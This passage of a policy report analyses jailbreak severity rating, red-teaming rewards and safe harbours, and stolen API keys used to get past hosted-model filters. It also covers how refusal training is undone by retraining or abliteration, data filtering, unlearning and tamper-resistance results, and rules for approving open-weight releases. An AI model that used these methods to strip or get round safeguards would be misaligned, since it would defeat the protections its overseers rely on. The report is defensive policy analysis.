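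To defend a ban on every answer, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends again on how serious the jailbreak was.

The second reply is that access can gradually give away the model. With enough questions and answers, a foreign company can train its own model to imitate the original, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can, with much effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes that version. The comparison is persuasive but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

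The government's case looks weak when applied to ordinary use of a model, stronger for specific dangerous answers, and strongest for foreign employees who can handle the weights. But those employees may be the people a company needs to fix a jailbreak.

No court appears to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties had also asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology. Kessler later told the House committee that letters imposing such controls don't need the same review by other departments as licence applications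 do. Kessler added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The department took a more cautious approach when it wrote a formal rule about remote access in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) sets out the rule, which aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad by requiring a licence for the chips that go into the data centres. A chatbot's reply is harder to classify as an export than a chip that crosses a border, which plainly is one.

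The June order may also have made some customers prefer models that nobody can switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised borderless access. Z.ai must have built the model well before then, so at most the order explains the advertising. Any customers who switched for this reason would be using models that the developer can't patch after a jailbreak.

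### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can discuss them in the same terms. Anthropic published an early version in July 2026. It covers only cyber jailbreaks and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one before.

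The rating depends on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once someone knows it. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

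In one hypothetical case, a student finds a jailbreak that makes a model point out one old flaw in one program. Free scanning tools already detect the flaw, and the student posts the jailbreak on a public forum. In a second hypothetical case, a professional tester works for three months and finds a jailbreak that makes the model write expert-quality attack code for many kinds of system. The tester tells only the developer.

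| Criterion | The student's jailbreak | The tester's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None; free tools find the same flaw | Very high; the output would speed up experts |
| Breadth | Lowest; one flaw only | High; many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | High; it works on the first try | High, for anyone who has the technique |
| Discoverability | Highest; it is already public | Lowest; it took months and is confidential |
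| Result | Level 0 | A serious rating, which could rise if the technique leaked |

The student's jailbreak gets level 0 even though anyone can use it, because the scoring stops when capability gain is zero. For other jailbreaks, the developer adds up the four scores to find the level. It may then raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but not lower it.

Capability gain is the most important criterion and probably the hardest to agree on, because it depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. The scale's baseline therefore shifts over time, the same problem that makes marginal risk awkward as a basis for policy. As freely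 available models improve, developers can give lower ratings to jailbreaks that unlock the same abilities.

The scale might not have settled the June dispute either. Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain based on Anthropic's evidence, but the government would presumably have challenged that evidence. A developer also has a commercial reason to give low scores to jailbreaks of its own models. The scores would be more credible if an outside body, such as CAISI, assigned them or at least checked them.

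### Rewards and legal protection for reporters

A developer can fix a jailbreak sooner if the person who finds it reports it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks of the model. Companies use HackerOne to receive reports of security flaws, and often pay for them. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

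Rewards can also show how hard a model is to jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an earlier set of filters, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total. A criminal buyer might pay more than that for a broad jailbreak of a leading model, so rewards probably mainly attract people who would rather report a jailbreak than sell it but need a reason to spend weeks looking for one.

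Testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service, so the developer could close the accounts of researchers outside these programmes or threaten to sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise to do neither to people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The promise not to close accounts matters a great deal, because researchers can't test a closed model without an account.

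American law gives testers only partial protection. Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy was also written for people who look for security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm.

Attackers will say they are researchers to get the protection of a safe harbour. Developers can reduce this problem by protecting only people who register before they start, or who report what they find within a few days and keep it confidential until there is a fix. A criminal could still register, but would have to hand over the jailbreak to keep the protection.

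### Stolen and resold accounts

Account suspension works badly when the person using the account isn't its owner. Business customers usually reach a closed model with an API key, a long password that their software sends with each request. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense and under the customer's name, so any identity checks the developer made will identify the customer instead of the thief. The developer has to cancel the key without cutting off the customer, and the thief may have other stolen keys.

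In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used keys stolen from paying customers to reach its Azure OpenAI service, built software that got around the service's safeguards, and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the images included fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

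An American court can order companies within its reach to hand over a domain name or stop hosting a server, although it may never collect damages from a defendant in Iran. Such an order interrupts the service for all its buyers at once and may produce evidence about who the sellers and buyers are. The sellers can rebuild elsewhere as long as the model company's customers keep leaving their API keys exposed to theft.

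Computer-misuse law applies fairly easily to stolen keys. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits both using a computer without authorisation and fraudulently trading in passwords. Microsoft relied on the Act and also brought claims under copyright, trademark and racketeering law.

The Act applies much less clearly when someone jailbreaks a model through an account they pay for. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a police database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the Act. His purpose was improper, but he was entitled to use the database. A paying customer can make a similar argument. A prosecutor might reply that the filter is a barrier and the customer broke through it, but the filter controls what the model will answer, and the customer was already allowed to send it questions.

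Resellers who open accounts honestly and then share them break their contract with the developer, which can close the accounts and sue. If a reseller gave a false name or paid with a stolen card, prosecutors can also use fraud and identity-theft laws. Developers may notice shared accounts before any case reaches court, because an account that sends requests day and night from a dozen countries probably has more than one user.

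## Can the safeguards of an open-weight model be made to last?

No known safeguard will stop a skilled and well-funded attacker who has a model's weights, but some last much longer than others. The most durable ones keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes trillions of words. Refusal training comes later and is short by comparison. It changes how the model responds to a question about explosives but leaves its knowledge of chemistry intact, so someone who removes the safeguards doesn't have to teach the model anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites a description of such training as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

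*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added after pretraining have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. In each step, the training program processes a batch of text and slightly adjusts the weights. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous capability as models get larger.

### Leaving dangerous material out

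If a model has never learned something, removing its refusals won't reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, had a small model check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

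The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on subjects related to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. They then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best later-stage methods, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the later-stage safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its help desk is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

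Ten thousand steps is not much, however. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good text to train on. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. An attacker who already had such a collection could do the rest cheaply.

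Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a farming article that mentions a disease loses only a few words. Their models had up to 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which is close to medicine, but not of other subjects.

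Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing a leading method that removes knowledge after training. Whichever method protected them, larger models needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, relative to their original training. This is a reason for caution about much bigger models, such as the invented Alder, which has nearly 40 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

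OpenAI had less success with filtering. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had not had its biology data halved. The two performed about equally well at biology, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b was still trained on much of the biology text. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and note that developers often don't publish how much they filtered.

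Retraining can also restore abilities in filtered biological models, which work with genes or proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which retraining improved some dual-use abilities of a model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. Nobody knows how capable that model would have been without the filtering.

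Filtering seems to work best for specialised scientific knowledge. It works poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, because these don't depend on a small set of facts. Cybersecurity is also difficult, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering may therefore help prevent a rare biological catastrophe, but it would do little about fraud, harassment or hacking, which are much more common.

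### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A user could get much the same result by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search engine could find such material without the model, so the model may add little. The model might still explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone, but it would need to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own fields more effectively than novices do, and suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a filtered model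 with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one.

Circuit breaking, a later-stage method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, did stop models from using the supplied abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected models better than either method alone against several kinds of attack. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

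### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before or during the most expensive part of training. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter afterwards may have to start training again. Removing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, would be far cheaper.

Rathi and Radford tested RMU, one of the strongest unlearning methods. RMU trains a model until the model's internal activity on a chosen subject is close to random, while trying to preserve its activity on everything else. At first RMU suppressed medical knowledge much more than filtering did, but the knowledge began to return almost as soon as retraining started. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking matched filtering in the initial tests, with a similarly small effect on general ability, but it also failed quickly under retraining.

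Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, report that researchers have recently reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning methods have been shown to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. If so, unlearning has much the same weakness as refusal training.

Teaching a model falsehoods has not worked any better. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers altered to be full of errors during the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

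### Training a model to resist change

A developer can also simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a prominent method of this kind, in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations in which TAR resisted retraining poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate.

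According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have found that even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. A defence trained against one kind of attack may fail against another, and its inventors may not have looked for the most effective attack. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests because researchers had been using different attacks and measures. It found that current defences added after pretraining largely fail under systematic testing.

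Researchers are now trying to build in resistance earlier, during pretraining. *DETER* (2026), published in November, examines whether developers could use dangerous text on a subject at that stage to make a model harder to retrain on that subject, instead of just discarding the text. It also cites evidence that stronger retraining settings can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier work, so any new method will need testing by people who want to break it.

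A defence has to hold against everyone, because one successful attacker can publish the altered weights. This is a bigger problem for refusals than for knowledge filtered out of the training data. Many people who modify models want one that answers everything, and removing refusals takes little effort. Restoring knowledge of biological weapons requires specialised material, and far fewer people are likely to have both the means to do it and the desire to distribute the result.

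### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Refusals are so easy to remove that a developer can learn more by testing what its model could do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than those most real attackers have.

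The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and taught it to make better use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges in which it could run programs and see the results.

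Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released and judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a "High" model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In cybersecurity, the altered model never beat o3, and neither could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

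The researchers also compared the model with open-weight models from other developers. On most biology tests, at least one of these scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss-120b. The altered version was generally the strongest, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained the others in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much it added. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI published the weights of the unaltered model.

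This was a much more informative test than counting how often the released model refused. But OpenAI chose the attackers, the tests and the threshold, and it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that better tools might have improved the model's performance, and that they didn't try restoring the biological text OpenAI had filtered out. It is also only moderately reassuring that the model was no more capable than o3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one of the biology tests.

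The result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to eight months, some probably reached a similar level between October 2025 and March 2026. AISI's tests showed that open-weight models have also improved at cyberattacks. Repeating the original tests on a leading open-weight model today could easily produce a different result.

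### What a rule could require

A government with the legal power to block a release could require developers to run a test like OpenAI's beforehand. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests under hostile retraining necessary before release. The rule would have to specify who attacks the model, how much they can spend, and which results block release.

The developer knows its model best but has an incentive to test the safeguards against weak attacks. Outside testers, whether from a government institute or an independent company, would be more credible, but they would need the weights, because a tester who can only send questions can't try to retrain the model. The developer would then have to trust them to keep the weights secure.

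The testers' budget should depend on which attackers the rule is meant to stop. With $1,000, testers could rent enough computing power to repeat several times the retraining that O'Brien and colleagues used on their small models, but they couldn't assemble a specialist dataset. A model might pass that test even though a professional team could still remove its safeguards. A budget in the millions would let testers match such a team, but many small developers couldn't afford the test. A regulator could require the expensive test only for models close to the leading ones, or pay for it.

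The choice of blocking result matters most, as gpt-oss-120b illustrates:

| What would block publication | Result for gpt-oss-120b in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can remove the refusals | Blocked | Nearly every model fails, except perhaps one that never refused |
| The altered model exceeds a fixed level of dangerous capability | Allowed, on OpenAI's judgment | Someone must choose the level and measure it reliably |
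| The altered model is substantially more dangerous than existing open-weight models | Probably allowed | The baseline rises with every release |

The first standard would reward weak safeguards, because a developer could pass by training its model to refuse as rarely as GLM-5.2 does, leaving attackers almost nothing to remove. The third relies on a moving baseline, which is a general problem with marginal risk, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

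A fixed level of capability is the most sensible standard, since it means assuming that the refusals will be removed and measuring how dangerous the model would be without them. It also rewards effective filtering, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and is expensive to retrain would score lower. Tse and colleagues similarly propose allowing full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions without safeguards. Models with higher but tolerable risk would get a restricted or staged release, and developers would withhold the most dangerous ones.

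Few developers have published tests of what attackers could do by altering their models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six described some effort to select safer training data. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of what attackers could do. Developers may have done more than they reported. As of mid-2026, no other major developer appears to have published a comparable test.

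Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows why the omission matters. In their account of the staged release, Tse and colleagues don't mention any attempt to retrain the model as an attacker would. Abliteration.ai was selling access to an altered version within a week.

### Could any developer pass?

Supporters of mandatory tests argue that developers should have evidence before deciding to publish a model, because that is the last decision they fully control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tech Against Terrorism's director wants developers of leading open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards and publish the results.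 If the safeguards can be removed from a highly capable model, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release.

Opponents of such a test reply that no developer could pass it. Casper and colleagues, who want more research on tamper resistance, say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult enough. Opponents therefore see the test as a ban on publishing capable models, which would also take those models away from defenders who run them on their own machines and from safety researchers who need the weights.

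This is a decisive objection to requiring refusals that nobody can remove, but a much weaker one to requiring a fixed limit on capability. By OpenAI's assessment, gpt-oss-120b stayed within such a limit, and many smaller models would do so easily. Making safeguards harder to remove still has value even though some attackers will succeed, because far fewer people will try to restore an ability if doing so costs $200,000 instead of $100.

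But a limit set at OpenAI's "High" level might well block the strongest open-weight models of December 2026. Filtering might bring some of them below that level in biology. In cybersecurity, nobody has shown how to separate an attacker's knowledge from a defender's, so a developer might have to make its model worse at legitimate work or keep the weights private. The alternative to a limit is to accept that people will use the most capable open-weight models without safeguards.

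A government unwilling to block releases could still require developers to run the tests and publish the results. Hosting platforms and inference providers could then decide, before altered versions appear, which models need identity checks, and defenders would know which abilities to prepare for. The main danger is that detailed results could help attackers. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by describing their methods only in general terms and keeping the altered weights private.

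## Can governments stop model weights from being published or exported?

A government can stop a company under its jurisdiction from publishing a model's weights if it acts before the files go online. As of December 2026, the United States had no rule in force designed to do this. Its one export control on weights exempted published models, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous release.

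### What American export law covers

Export controls are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department added the weights of the largest AI models to its control list. Companies needed a licence to send a model's weights to most of the world if training the model had taken more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies.

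That is a high threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. If Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10^24, which is about a sixteenth of the threshold.

Some much larger models would also fall below it, because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations, fewer than Alder took. Developers have since used more computation for training, but the number of weights alone still doesn't determine which models a threshold of this kind would cover.

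The rule also exempted any weights that their developer had published. A developer therefore needed a licence to send a very large model to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same file publicly. American export rules generally leave published information alone, since a licence achieves little when the recipient can download the file. The department also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published one as well, so every stronger open-weight release would have left fewer models under control.

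Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, most of which concerned chips, and told officials not to enforce it. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, confirmed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the administration was not enforcing the controls on models. The administration doesn't appear to have published a formal repeal.

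The exemption for published information has limits. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post certain computer files online if a machine can use them directly to make a gun. The department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models without waiting for Congress, but a publisher would almost certainly challenge it in court.

### Where export controls can still work

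Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages that a product has to pass through and that involve few companies.

Before publication, only the developer and perhaps a cloud company hold the weights, so a government order at that point could prevent every later copy. Export controls work better alongside a duty to test models, because the government would need to know that a release was coming and have some reason to think the model dangerous.

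Governments can also restrict access to chips. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and few companies make them. The United States already restricts their sale to China, and in November 2026 it extended those restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls can delay a foreign developer's next model, but they don't affect models it has already published.

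Restricted chips also get past chip controls. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. It isn't clear how many the government thinks Moonshot has. The company also reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. Chip controls may have delayed Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they didn't prevent its release that month. It became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

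Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Distillation requires many answers from a model, so restricting access to a closed model's service is another way to limit it. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. Better identity checks would make this slower and more expensive, but they would also burden ordinary foreign customers, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models did.

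Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), the developer of GLM-5.3, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list limits what American companies may supply to Zhipu, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading what Zhipu gives away.

Export controls also do little to prevent misuse at home. A fraudster in Ohio who downloads an unguarded model from a server in Virginia hasn't exported anything. An article in Just Security makes this objection to controls on open models, and adds that they would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access for everyone. It proposes deciding whether to control each model individually. That would limit the loss of open access to the few models worth controlling, but someone would still have to identify those models before they were published.

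### Approval before release

An approval rule applies to publication itself, so it avoids the question of what counts as an export. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. A third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

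*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
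| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer may not release an advanced model until the regulator agrees. The SAFE AI draft would require models to meet government standards and evaluators to test them before a company uses them, even internally. Testing that early matters for open weights because a company may use a model internally for months before publishing it, so evaluators would see the model while only that company had a copy.

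Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI draft the strongest of the three, but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Based on estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, somebody will probably have published an open-weight model as capable as the best closed models of December 2026 at least a year earlier.

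The comparison omits open weights, foreign developers and altered models. Whether the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft cover them depends on how each defines a release, a developer and a model.

If "release" includes posting weights for download, an approval rule suits open-weight models well, since publication is the last step the developer controls. But approval would be effectively permanent, because even the Commerce Secretary's emergency power couldn't recall copies already downloaded. A sensible regulator would therefore test open-weight models with their refusals removed and hold them to a stricter standard than closed ones.

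The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that had trained a large enough model, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That includes foreign developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot, which have American customers, but the regulator can't place evaluators in a Beijing office and may struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in the United States. It could instead forbid American hosting platforms and inference providers to offer models that lack approval, though American users could still download the weights from a site abroad.

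**Modified versions.** According to the same FRONTIER summary, the operations in a model's original training run and in "any subsequent substantial modification" both count towards a threshold of 10^26, so an altered version of a covered model would still be over it. But the modifier might not be a "frontier developer", which means someone who has trained such a model or started to. Fine-tuning is training, but abliteration edits the weights directly and arguably involves no training. Someone who used abliteration might fall outside the definition while publishing a more dangerous model.

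Requiring separate approval for each altered version would be hard to enforce. Modifiers publish hundreds of newly unguarded models a month. Most would be too small to need approval, but a modifier who doesn't want to be found is unlikely to apply for the rest. The regulator would do better to assume that altered versions will follow when deciding whether to approve the original.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, could leave out open-weight models by accident. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would cover a system offered to others only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer that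 gives its weights away may never earn that much from them. If the bill did cover such a developer, it would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies.

Senate leaders have also discussed giving the government power to block releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a block in federal court. The draft, which they had not published, would also have overridden state AI laws.

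Any of these bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, and that an exit poll found AI and data centres had weighed heavily with more than half of voters. All but one of the sponsors of the three approval bills are Democrats. President Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

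### The August 2026 exemption

The Trump administration's testing programme leaves out the models that are hardest to control after release. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up the voluntary programme, in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. According to people familiar with the matter cited by The Straits Times, officials told American AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover Chinese developers' open-weight models.

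At a security conference in Las Vegas, national cyber director Sean Cairncross said the administration was avoiding regulation because it would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it had gone through the process. He also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Testing Chinese open-weight models wouldn't have prevented that, but a formal review might have led to pressure to restrict open models in general.

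The government probably lost little information through the exemption. Anyone can download published weights, so its evaluators can test them without the developer's permission, and they have tested several Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They do need permission to test a model before its release, but Chinese developers might have refused to join a voluntary programme anyway, particularly one run by a government that accuses them of theft.

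OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submit their closed models for outside examination, even though they can still patch or withdraw them after release. Moonshot can publish an open-weight model, which can't be recalled, without anyone outside the company having to examine it first. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. If the Act keeps the same exemption, it will also formalise this difference in treatment.

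### Anthropic, the open-weight companies and the House committees

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, so the August decision was a setback for the company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes an outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. The outline included independent testing, government authority to block models judged unsafe, and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Anthropic sells only closed models, and a rule that kept its free competitors off the market would help its business. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about those competitors, though several of those claims agree with government tests.

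Anthropic's record on legislation is also less consistent than these proposals suggest. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

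In a joint letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies that depend on open models opposed broad restrictions on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models are good for the long-term development of AI and help to make it more secure. The security argument has some support, since defenders use open models and more people can look for flaws in them. But it is weaker for new models than for those defenders already have, because a new model's offensive capabilities will reach everyone on the same day as its defensive ones.

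The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report in November 2026, after seven months of investigation. Their recommendations come under five headings:

- build an American alternative to Chinese models
- know what models are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on those who illicitly extract American models' capabilities
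- set durable rules and work with allies

None of these headings is a ban on publishing or downloading weights. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone network equipment, which spread through rural America because it was cheap, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The committees think models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The heading "Know what is running" addresses this problem, since a company can't replace a model, or fix a flaw in it, without knowing it has the model.

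The committees worry mostly about dependence on China. Their first recommendation would reduce that dependence, but it could make unguarded models more capable. They note that someone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removing them from an equally strong American model with published weights would be about as easy, unless its developer had taken unusual care with the training data. Congress could fund an American alternative on condition that the developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data and tests the model as an attacker would. This would at least tie safety requirements to funding the developer wants.

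### Are weights speech?

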